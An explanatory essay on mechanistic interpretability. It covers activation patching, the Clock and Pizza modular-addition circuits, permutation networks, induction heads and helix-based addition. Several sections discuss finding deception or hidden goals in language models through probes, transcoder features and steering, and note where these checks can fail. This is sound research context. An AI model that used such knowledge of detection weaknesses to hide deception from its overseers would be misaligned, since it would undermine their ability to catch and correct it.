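# Interpreting language models without knowing the human concepts they represent

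## What it would mean to interpret a model without human concepts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. A training process adjusts these numbers, often billions of them, until the network does its task well, so researchers have to discover afterwards what procedure it has learned. If the network does arithmetic, that procedure is a piece of mathematics. But for language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of the answers that matter for safety concern people, such as whether the model is deceiving a user or pursuing a goal that it doesn't disclose when asked. How much of such a model could someone understand if they were excellent at mathematics but knew nothing about human beings?

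### How a language model turns text into numbers

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in a sequence. Before the network runs, software replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the network never receives letters. The network then uses a table of learned values, called the embedding, to convert each token number into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones.

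Almost every current language model is a transformer, an architecture that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in terms of a residual stream, a running total that each token position carries from the first layer to the last. The stream begins as the token's embedding. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so that at the end

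final vector = embedding + everything the attention layers added + everything the MLP layers added.

One more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The network's weights are the fixed numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input.

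An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, through units known as neurons that pass on a signal only when it is strong enough. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and what one head adds at position i is

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j, A_ij is how heavily position i draws on position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies and in what form. Where to copy from and what to copy are separate parts of the arithmetic, so an analyst can study them one at a time. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank". If "water", "mud" and "fish" stand nearby, attention heads can bring that information to the position of "bank" and shift its vector from the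 financial sense towards the riverside one.

An even simpler case is a network with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues analyze first. It consists of just the embedding matrix followed by the unembedding matrix. Their product is a table with a row and a column for every token, and at best its entries approximate the log-probability that one token follows another. For example, "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". Someone who has never seen either word can still multiply the matrices and find that one token number strongly predicts another. But learning that the pair names an American president takes outside knowledge, or at least much more than this one table.

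### Features, circuits and the experiments that test them

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space. They call a direction, or a single unit, a feature when they treat it as one meaningful variable. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Some features are harder to name. Training favours any distinction that improves prediction,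 and Beckmann and Queloz warn that some of these distinctions will match no human concept.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap slightly. This works because only a few features are active at any moment, but it makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since each can take part in dozens of unrelated features. The most popular tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

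A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example, tiny and much less messy than real circuits, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the score of "Prize".

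Researchers test whether a component does what they think it does by changing its activation. In ablation, they replace the activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. This removes everything the component carries at once. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher then repeats the swap for every other component of interest.

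The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the Nobel example, the necessity test identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. The sufficiency test identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects everything computed before it.

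A mathematician who didn't know what a museum is could carry out these steps, but someone has to know enough to choose the prompts. Whoever paired the Louvre with the Colosseum knew that both are landmarks and that they are in different cities. If they had paired the English sentence with its Italian translation instead, the same procedure would have located the part of the model that responds to the language. The procedure can't detect what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss any component that responds equally to both as political leaders. The choice of prompts therefore determines which question the experiment answers.

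### Reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods into two approaches. Reverse engineering "identifies the roles of network components". Concept-based interpretability "identifies network components for given roles", starting with an idea that people already have, such as honesty, and searching the network for something that corresponds to it.

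Reverse engineering has three steps: decomposition, description and validation. Researchers first split the network's activations or weights into simpler parts. They then form a hypothesis about what activates each part or what its activity causes later in the network. This step is called labelling when the hypothesis is in words. Finally, they test the hypothesis by its predictions. They might predict how active the part will be on new inputs or how ablating it will affect later components, or they might build a replacement by hand and check that the network still works with it. If the predictions fail, either the description was wrong or the decomposition split the network into the wrong parts, and the researchers start again from that step.

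Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because networks often solve problems in ways that people would not. Their clearest example is a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only in retrospect. If they had looked for a network that carried digits, as a person might, they would have found nothing.

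Concept-based work has the opposite strengths. Its standard tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. To train one, someone must understand the concept well enough to label each example correctly. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing can find only what researchers were already looking for. Probing can also find a pattern that merely correlates with the concept in the examples and that the network never uses to produce its output.

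Reverse engineering can also depend on human concepts, so it is not cleanly separate from concept-based work. Researchers most often describe a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and saying what they have in common, which draws on the readers' own concepts. Human concepts can enter even earlier. Research on circuits normally starts with choosing a task for the model to perform, and Sharkey and colleagues class this step as concept-based because the researchers decide what counts as one task. One of the most studied circuits completes sentences of the form "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Even if every later step in such a study were pure computation, the study would still depend on someone knowing that stories have givers and receivers.

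### A human-blind interpreter and three levels of access

A human-blind interpreter is a person or an AI that analyses a network while knowing mathematics and science but nothing of human language, psychology or society. What it could achieve depends on what it can see. With numbers-only access, it sees weights, activations and token numbers, but no readable text. With text access, an interpreter can also read and understand the text that the model processes. With label access, it also has examples that people have sorted by a concept, such as honesty.

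Only the first level is strictly compatible with not knowing human concepts, because anyone who understands ordinary text has already learned a language and, with it, a great deal about the people who speak it. The other two levels are useful for measuring how much has to be added before a given interpretability task becomes possible.

Suppose a language model contains a unit whose activation is high when the text contains a lie. An interpreter that has only the numbers sees a unit that is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. It can list the token IDs that precede the activity, use the weights to trace which earlier heads and neurons drive the unit, and find the later components that depend on it. It can also ablate the unit and record which output tokens become more or less likely. With luck, it might establish that the unit is active when the current sentence conflicts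 with something that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. That would be a discovery about the computation, but it would not distinguish a lie from a joke, a line of dialogue in a novel, or a wrong option that the model is writing for a multiple-choice test.

Text access lets the interpreter read the passages in question, such as one in which a boy denies that he broke the window and another in which a salesman keeps quiet about a fault in the brakes. "Lies" is now the obvious label, though the unit may turn out to follow something nearby, such as talk about secrets. Actual features raise the same doubt. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, close relatives of the SAE, and lists the features it examines by layer, index number and name. Feature 97485 in layer 5 is named "deception and perception", feature 104915 in layer 12 is named "secret",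 and three separate features in layers 3 and 4 are all named "reveal". A human-blind interpreter would have the layers and index numbers but not the names. Even the names mostly describe subjects that a text can be about, rather than a model lying to its user. To get closer to that behaviour, the study steers the features, which means artificially altering their activations, and counts the prompts on which deception-related behaviour changes. Steering is arithmetic, but somebody who knows what deception is has to define which changes count.

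There is also a difference between a component that recognises deception and one that causes it. Sharkey and colleagues think that methods which reliably tell the two apart may be hard to develop, but that a cruder method which flags both would still help to catch the dangerous kind.

With label access, the interpreter can test the unit on a set of honest statements and a set of dishonest ones, including lies that never mention a secret. Someone who knew no English could run this test on sequences of token numbers and correctly report that the unit separates the two sets. The test still depends on human knowledge, because people had to decide which statements belonged in each set. If they overlooked that the dishonest statements were also longer, a unit that tracks length would pass the test, and an interpreter who couldn't read the statements would find it hard to recognize the problem.

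### Where the question comes from

The idea of an AI that is ignorant of people comes from proposals for building advanced AI safely. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger describes one that he calls STEM AI, which would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure that it thinks about nothing else. He argues that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people, and cites "Thoughts on Human Models", in which Kumar and Garrabrant call for more safety research that does without models of people. A serious drawback, he writes, is that STEM AI "can't be used to do alignment work", such as helping to make the next advanced AI safe, because its own safety depends on not thinking about humans at all, including about how to align AI systems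 with them. He allows one possible exception, technologies such as whole-brain emulation that might assist with alignment, but doubts even that. Hubinger does not consider in that section whether such a system could study the insides of another network. This looks like another exception, because a network's weights are a mathematical object, and a system confined to mathematics could analyse them without having to think about anything else.

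The size of the loophole depends on two questions. The first is which steps in finding deception, personas or hidden objectives require knowledge of people, and whether the interpreter must have that knowledge itself or can get it from texts and labels that others have prepared. The second is how much of what researchers have learned from small networks, where reverse engineering has been most complete, carries over to language models. An interpreter without human concepts would have to prove itself mainly on small mathematical networks, because those are the ones it could explain completely in terms it understands.

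## Reverse-engineering small networks trained on mathematical tasks

In modular addition, the numbers run from 0 to p−1, and a sum that reaches p wraps around and continues from 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, each as a token, and has to output the wrapped sum. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

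The network soon memorized the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorized answers would not have helped with pairs the network had never seen, so it must have learned some general procedure.

### How the network adds

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found works with angles. For a chosen frequency k, the embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values together, following two identities from school trigonometry, where x is the angle for a and y is the angle for b:

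cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

This gives the position of a+b on the circle. Wrapping around modulo p needs no extra step, because a full turn returns to the same point. The output matrices then give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One can do a small case by hand. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 3 sits at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 sits at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give

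cos(x + y) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(x + y) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

which is the point at 51.4°, the position of the number 1. The candidates then score as follows.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
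| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 1, scores 1, while its neighbours on the circle, 0 and 2, score 0.62. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap, because it spaces the numbers twice as far apart, so 0 and 2 are no longer next to 1. The right answer then scores 2 in total, and the runners-up score 0.40. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the runners-up would score 0.998, so one frequency would leave almost no margin. Beckmann and Queloz compare the solution to running the same clock at several speeds at once. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed in most detail uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

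### How the researchers checked it

Nanda and colleagues found their first clue by applying the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial weight, and later layers mainly used five of them. The same five appeared in the matrix that converts neuron activations into output scores. Between the embedding and this matrix, 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a simple formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

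They then ablated parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's loss (its average error) significantly worse. Removing everything except the five improved the loss by 70%, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise that hurt the network's performance. When they deleted the ten directions in the neuron activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

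This explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues computed two progress measures for earlier stages of training, which track a circuit before its effects are visible in behaviour. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, and excluded loss with only those five removed. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, test performance barely moved, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was already coming to rely on the circuit. Test performance jumped only afterwards, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers that were no longer needed.

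*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. But researchers have to know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can look for them in earlier versions, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

### What the researchers had to know

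None of this work required psychology, or even language. The researchers knew the task because they had chosen it, but an interpreter with numbers-only access could have worked it out by running the network on all 12,769 pairs and putting the answers in a table. Even if somebody had shuffled the token numbers, a mathematician would see that the table obeys the rules of a group (a set with a well-behaved way of combining its members), and every group with 113 members is addition modulo 113 with its members renamed.

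Fourier analysis was harder to do without. The pattern in the embedding is easy to miss until a Fourier transform makes it obvious, and an interpreter who had never heard of sines and cosines might have seen only 113 lists of unremarkable numbers. So the researchers did bring their own concepts to the network, but these were mathematical concepts, which a human-blind interpreter has by definition. The result is therefore good evidence of what such an interpreter could do. Even so, knowing the right branch of mathematics may not be enough to determine what a network is doing.

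### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to always mix the two inputs equally. Both learned to place numbers on circles and got every answer right, but they used different algorithms. The network with ordinary attention used the procedure described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They call the other network's algorithm the Pizza.

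The Clock multiplies values that come from a by values that come from b, and attention makes this possible. A network with fixed attention can only average the two points before its neurons get to work. In the example with p = 7, the points for 3 and 5 average to a point in the direction of 4. Doubling that angle gives the direction of 8, which is the same as 1, and neurons can do the doubling approximately with absolute values. The averaged point is no longer on the circle, though. It lies only 0.62 of the way from the centre to the edge, and this shrinks every score at that frequency:

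Pizza score = |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Both 4+4 and 3+5 wrap around to 1, and a Clock network would give them the same scores. A Pizza network with frequencies 1 and 2 would give the right answer a score of 2 and the next-best answer 0.40 for 4+4, but only 0.85 and 0.34 for 3+5. If two numbers sit on opposite sides of a circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

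The researchers could tell the algorithms apart because they had both formulas. When they isolated one circle at a time in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock formula could easily have taken it for a mostly correct explanation with some noise, even though the network was not using the Clock algorithm.

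Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually, and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks switched only at higher strengths. Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers on circles, and the share was roughly 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have come close to one, but others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study.

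*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same abstract algorithm. The Chinese Remainder Theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks approximate this method. For example, one group of neurons in a Pizza network responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number. Groups with other spacings narrow it down further. Clock networks show the same pattern. Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

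### Three explanations of one permutation network

A longer disagreement concerns permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call this group S5. Three research teams trained networks with a single hidden layer to take two permutations and output the result of combining them.

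In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained their networks with representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. They proposed that the embeddings look up a matrix for each input, the neurons multiply the two matrices, and the output layer compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. If the matrices are 2×2 rotations, this is exactly the modular addition algorithm, so the new explanation looked like a natural extension of one that researchers already trusted. Tests also supported the explanation. Scores calculated from only two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and using only those calculated scores reduced the network's test loss by 70%.

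Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They report that they started by staring at weights and activations, until they noticed a neuron whose inputs took only a handful of distinct values. These values were nearly constant within blocks of permutations called cosets. One coset, for instance, contains every permutation that puts object 5 in position 1. In their example of a neuron for this coset, each of the two permutations being combined contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the contributions sum to zero if and only if the combined permutation belongs to the coset. Whenever the neuron is active, the network can therefore rule out object 5 for position 1. There are 25 such pairings of objects and positions, which are enough to identify any permutation by elimination without any neuron having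 to multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups of S5 to find out which coset it used. They then changed the networks in ways that should break the circuit if their explanation was right. Swapping the embeddings for the first and second permutation cut accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100% because the two values still cancelled. They found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond a trivial one-dimensional case. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce output scores that correlate with those Chughtai and colleagues had predicted.

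Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) found that these interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. They repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. This is a particular problem for a human-blind interpreter, because such interventions require only arithmetic and would be one of its main ways of checking its work.

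Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. The program then returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. If the explanation is wrong or vague, this minimum is low but still valid.

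They ran the test on 100 networks trained on S5. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as checking every input. It guaranteed nothing for around half of the networks. The researchers looked inside these and found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways.

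According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier teams were right about individual neurons but missed how the neurons fit together. The neurons work in sets, each based on a few points that the permutations shuffle among themselves. In the most common case for S5, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of points, or 25. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn this four-dimensional representation much more often than another one. The rarer representation needs at least ten points, and so at least 100 neurons.

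A correct explanation can still get a low guarantee, because the guarantee also depends on how someone translates the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues admit that their translation may have been too pessimistic for cosets. Even so, the two earlier papers had claimed a complete account of these networks, and the best-tested account so far covers about half of them. More knowledge about people would not have helped the teams, who knew the task perfectly and could test every input but still disagreed about which mathematical structure the network was using.

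### Networks built with a known algorithm

Nobody could settle these arguments by looking up the answer, but researchers can avoid this problem by building the network themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. A person writes the program, for example to sort a list or count how often each token appears, in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. Someone testing an interpretability method can then compare its findings with the program.

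Compiled networks, however, are much tidier than trained ones. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, whereas a trained network may store many features in superposition. A method that works on compiled networks may therefore still fail on trained ones, though failure on compiled networks probably means the method has a serious flaw.

### Explaining tiny networks without a human reader

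The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, has looked for where full explanations of trained networks stop working. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and is trained to output the position of the second-largest.

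ARC's standard for an explanation resembles the one Wu and colleagues used, but requires an estimate instead of a guarantee. The estimate must be derived from the network's structure, not from counting its mistakes on samples. For a ten-parameter network that reads lists of two numbers, the researchers worked out from the weights that it errs only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated that it should err on about one in 13,000 lists. The measured error rate was very close to that. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to estimate the rate as accurately.

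They believe they more or less fully understand a 32-parameter network for lists of three. They only partly understood the next network they seriously worked on, which has 432 parameters and reads lists of ten. One of its 16 neurons roughly stores the largest number seen before the most recent one, and others store the largest number with one particular position left out. Using this idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of the trained network's remaining neurons had dense connections that they couldn't make sense of, and they had no way to keep track of the errors in their approximations. They therefore couldn't use what they knew to adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy.

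By comparison, the modular addition transformer has more than 200,000 parameters. Nanda and colleagues could explain it because the same few waves recur in almost every part of it, so a small amount of mathematics describes much of the network. Their explanation also had to meet a lower standard, since it could leave 5% of the variance in the output scores unexplained. ARC acknowledges this earlier research but still thinks the field is not close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's stricter standard.

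ARC's long-term aim is an algorithm that produces such estimates by itself, whether or not a person could follow the reasoning. ARC describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The algorithm would need almost no knowledge of people, only the network's weights, a description of the likely inputs and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate. The second-largest number in a list can be defined in one line, but deception would be much harder to define.

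## Whether circuits found in small models appear in language models

The induction head is the best-known circuit in a network trained on text. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. It is a good first test of whether circuits found in small models also appear in larger ones, because researchers understand it down to the weights in these small transformers and have since looked for it in models with billions of parameters.

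### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A before and A has just appeared again, the head raises the score of B. Researchers write this as A B … A → B.

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. For example, if the token numbers are 17, 42, 8, 3, 17, the second position holds 42 and now also records that 17 came before it.

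What the later head does with this record depends on how attention heads decide where to copy from. Each position i produces a query, W_Q · x_i, and each position j up to that point produces a key, W_K · x_j. The better a query and a key match, the more heavily position i draws on position j:

A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q · x_i) · (W_K · x_j)

The induction head's query contains the current token, and its keys contain what the previous-token head recorded. At the fifth position the query represents 17, and the only matching key is at the second position, where the previous-token head recorded that 17 came before, so the induction head attends to 42 and not to the earlier 17. Its other two matrices, W_V and W_O, copy that token, which raises the score of 42.

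This takes at least two layers, because the records have to exist before the later head can use them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report signs that GPT-2 also gets the same result in a different way. An earlier head looks up the position of the previous 17, and the later head moves one place forward from it. They define induction heads by behaviour because weights are much harder to analyze in large models with MLPs. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that following token's score.

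Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, run this test with 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and average each head's attention to the correct token over 1,000 sequences. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. A human-blind interpreter with numbers-only access could run the test exactly as the researchers did.

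In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also studied mathematically how the circuit forms. They proved that when a modified two-layer transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the input length.

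### The case for large models in 2022

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed neither change until the researchers modified the architecture so that a position's key could include the token before it.

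"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports causal evidence for small models. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The paper has no such experiments for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those, its evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during training, and it had only about 15 training snapshots of each large model. The paper also acknowledges another explanation. The jump in in-context learning might mark the point at which a model first combines heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Those other mechanisms might then account for some of the in-context learning, and larger models have more room for them.

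Their case for large models was therefore mostly that every measurement looked much the same at every model size, so the simplest guess was that the mechanism was the same too. They called this evidence preliminary and indirect.

They also found heads in a 40-layer model that pass the random-token test but do more than copy. One attends from words in a German sentence to the matching places in its English and French versions. Another works on lines such as "purple frog: 2" and "June lion: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The random-token test would identify both as induction heads but would not show that one matches translations and the other matches categories. An interpreter with numbers-only access might notice, on real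 text, that these heads often attend to places where no token repeats, but it would have trouble explaining why.

### Heads that carry tasks and meanings

In-context learning more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word. Yin and Steinhardt compared two explanations of this ability, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The output of function-vector heads encodes the task, so adding it to the model's activations can make the model carry out the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

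To find these heads, they averaged each head's activation over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's activation with its average. A head scored highly if this restored the right answer.

Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both tests, and in seven of the 12 models none did. But the scores were correlated, so an experiment that removed the strongest induction heads would also remove some heads that carried task information. Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing the induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the two effects widened with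 model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Olsson and colleagues' 2022 result partly holds for the quantity they measured, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with over 345 million parameters, induction heads still mattered more for this quantity than function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. But the result is a poor guide to few-shot learning in larger models, and a researcher who had tested only the smallest model would have had no reason to expect that.

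During training, induction heads appeared after around 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after around 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. If so, the mechanism researchers found in small models is real, but larger models partly replace it as they train.

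*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), finds a similar division within copying. The word "waxwing" takes three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head copies one token at a time, but Feucht and colleagues suspected that other heads copy the whole word at once. They looked for heads that raise the probability of a word's second token just before the word begins. The heads they found attend to the end of the word's earlier occurrence, where models tend to store its meaning. Most of them are not the heads that copy single tokens.

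They then removed each kind from Meta's language model Llama-2-7b. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Removing the token heads left it able to translate but unable to copy nonsense. When they removed 32 token heads and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, moving phrases around and changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Results for two other models were similar overall, though removing token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B.

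The main difficulty with induction heads for a human-blind interpreter is that the language-free test finds the heads that copy tokens but can miss the ones that copy meanings, because random tokens form no words. The new tests also required more human knowledge. Yin and Steinhardt needed sets of tasks with correct answers, which amounts to label access, and Feucht and colleagues needed lists of names and translations. An interpreter with only token numbers could probably find many multi-token words by noting which tokens nearly always occur together, but it would have no independent way to check that "college" and "school" are close in meaning.

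### Addition in language models

Arithmetic is a fairer test for such an interpreter, since the interpreter knows arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) asked whether language models add in the same way as the small modular addition networks. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

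A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people count in base ten, and a straight line for the overall size of the number. They call the result a generalized helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where the matrix C places these nine values in the residual stream. As in the Clock, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle has 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, so the answer ends in 5. On the period-100 circle, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which is the position of 95.

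They tested the helix by activation patching, running GPT-J on a sum with a wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with their fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

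They could not find the step that combines the angles. They suspect that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they could not isolate this, and they say that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. There is therefore strong evidence that the representation carries over to language models, but weaker evidence that the algorithm does.

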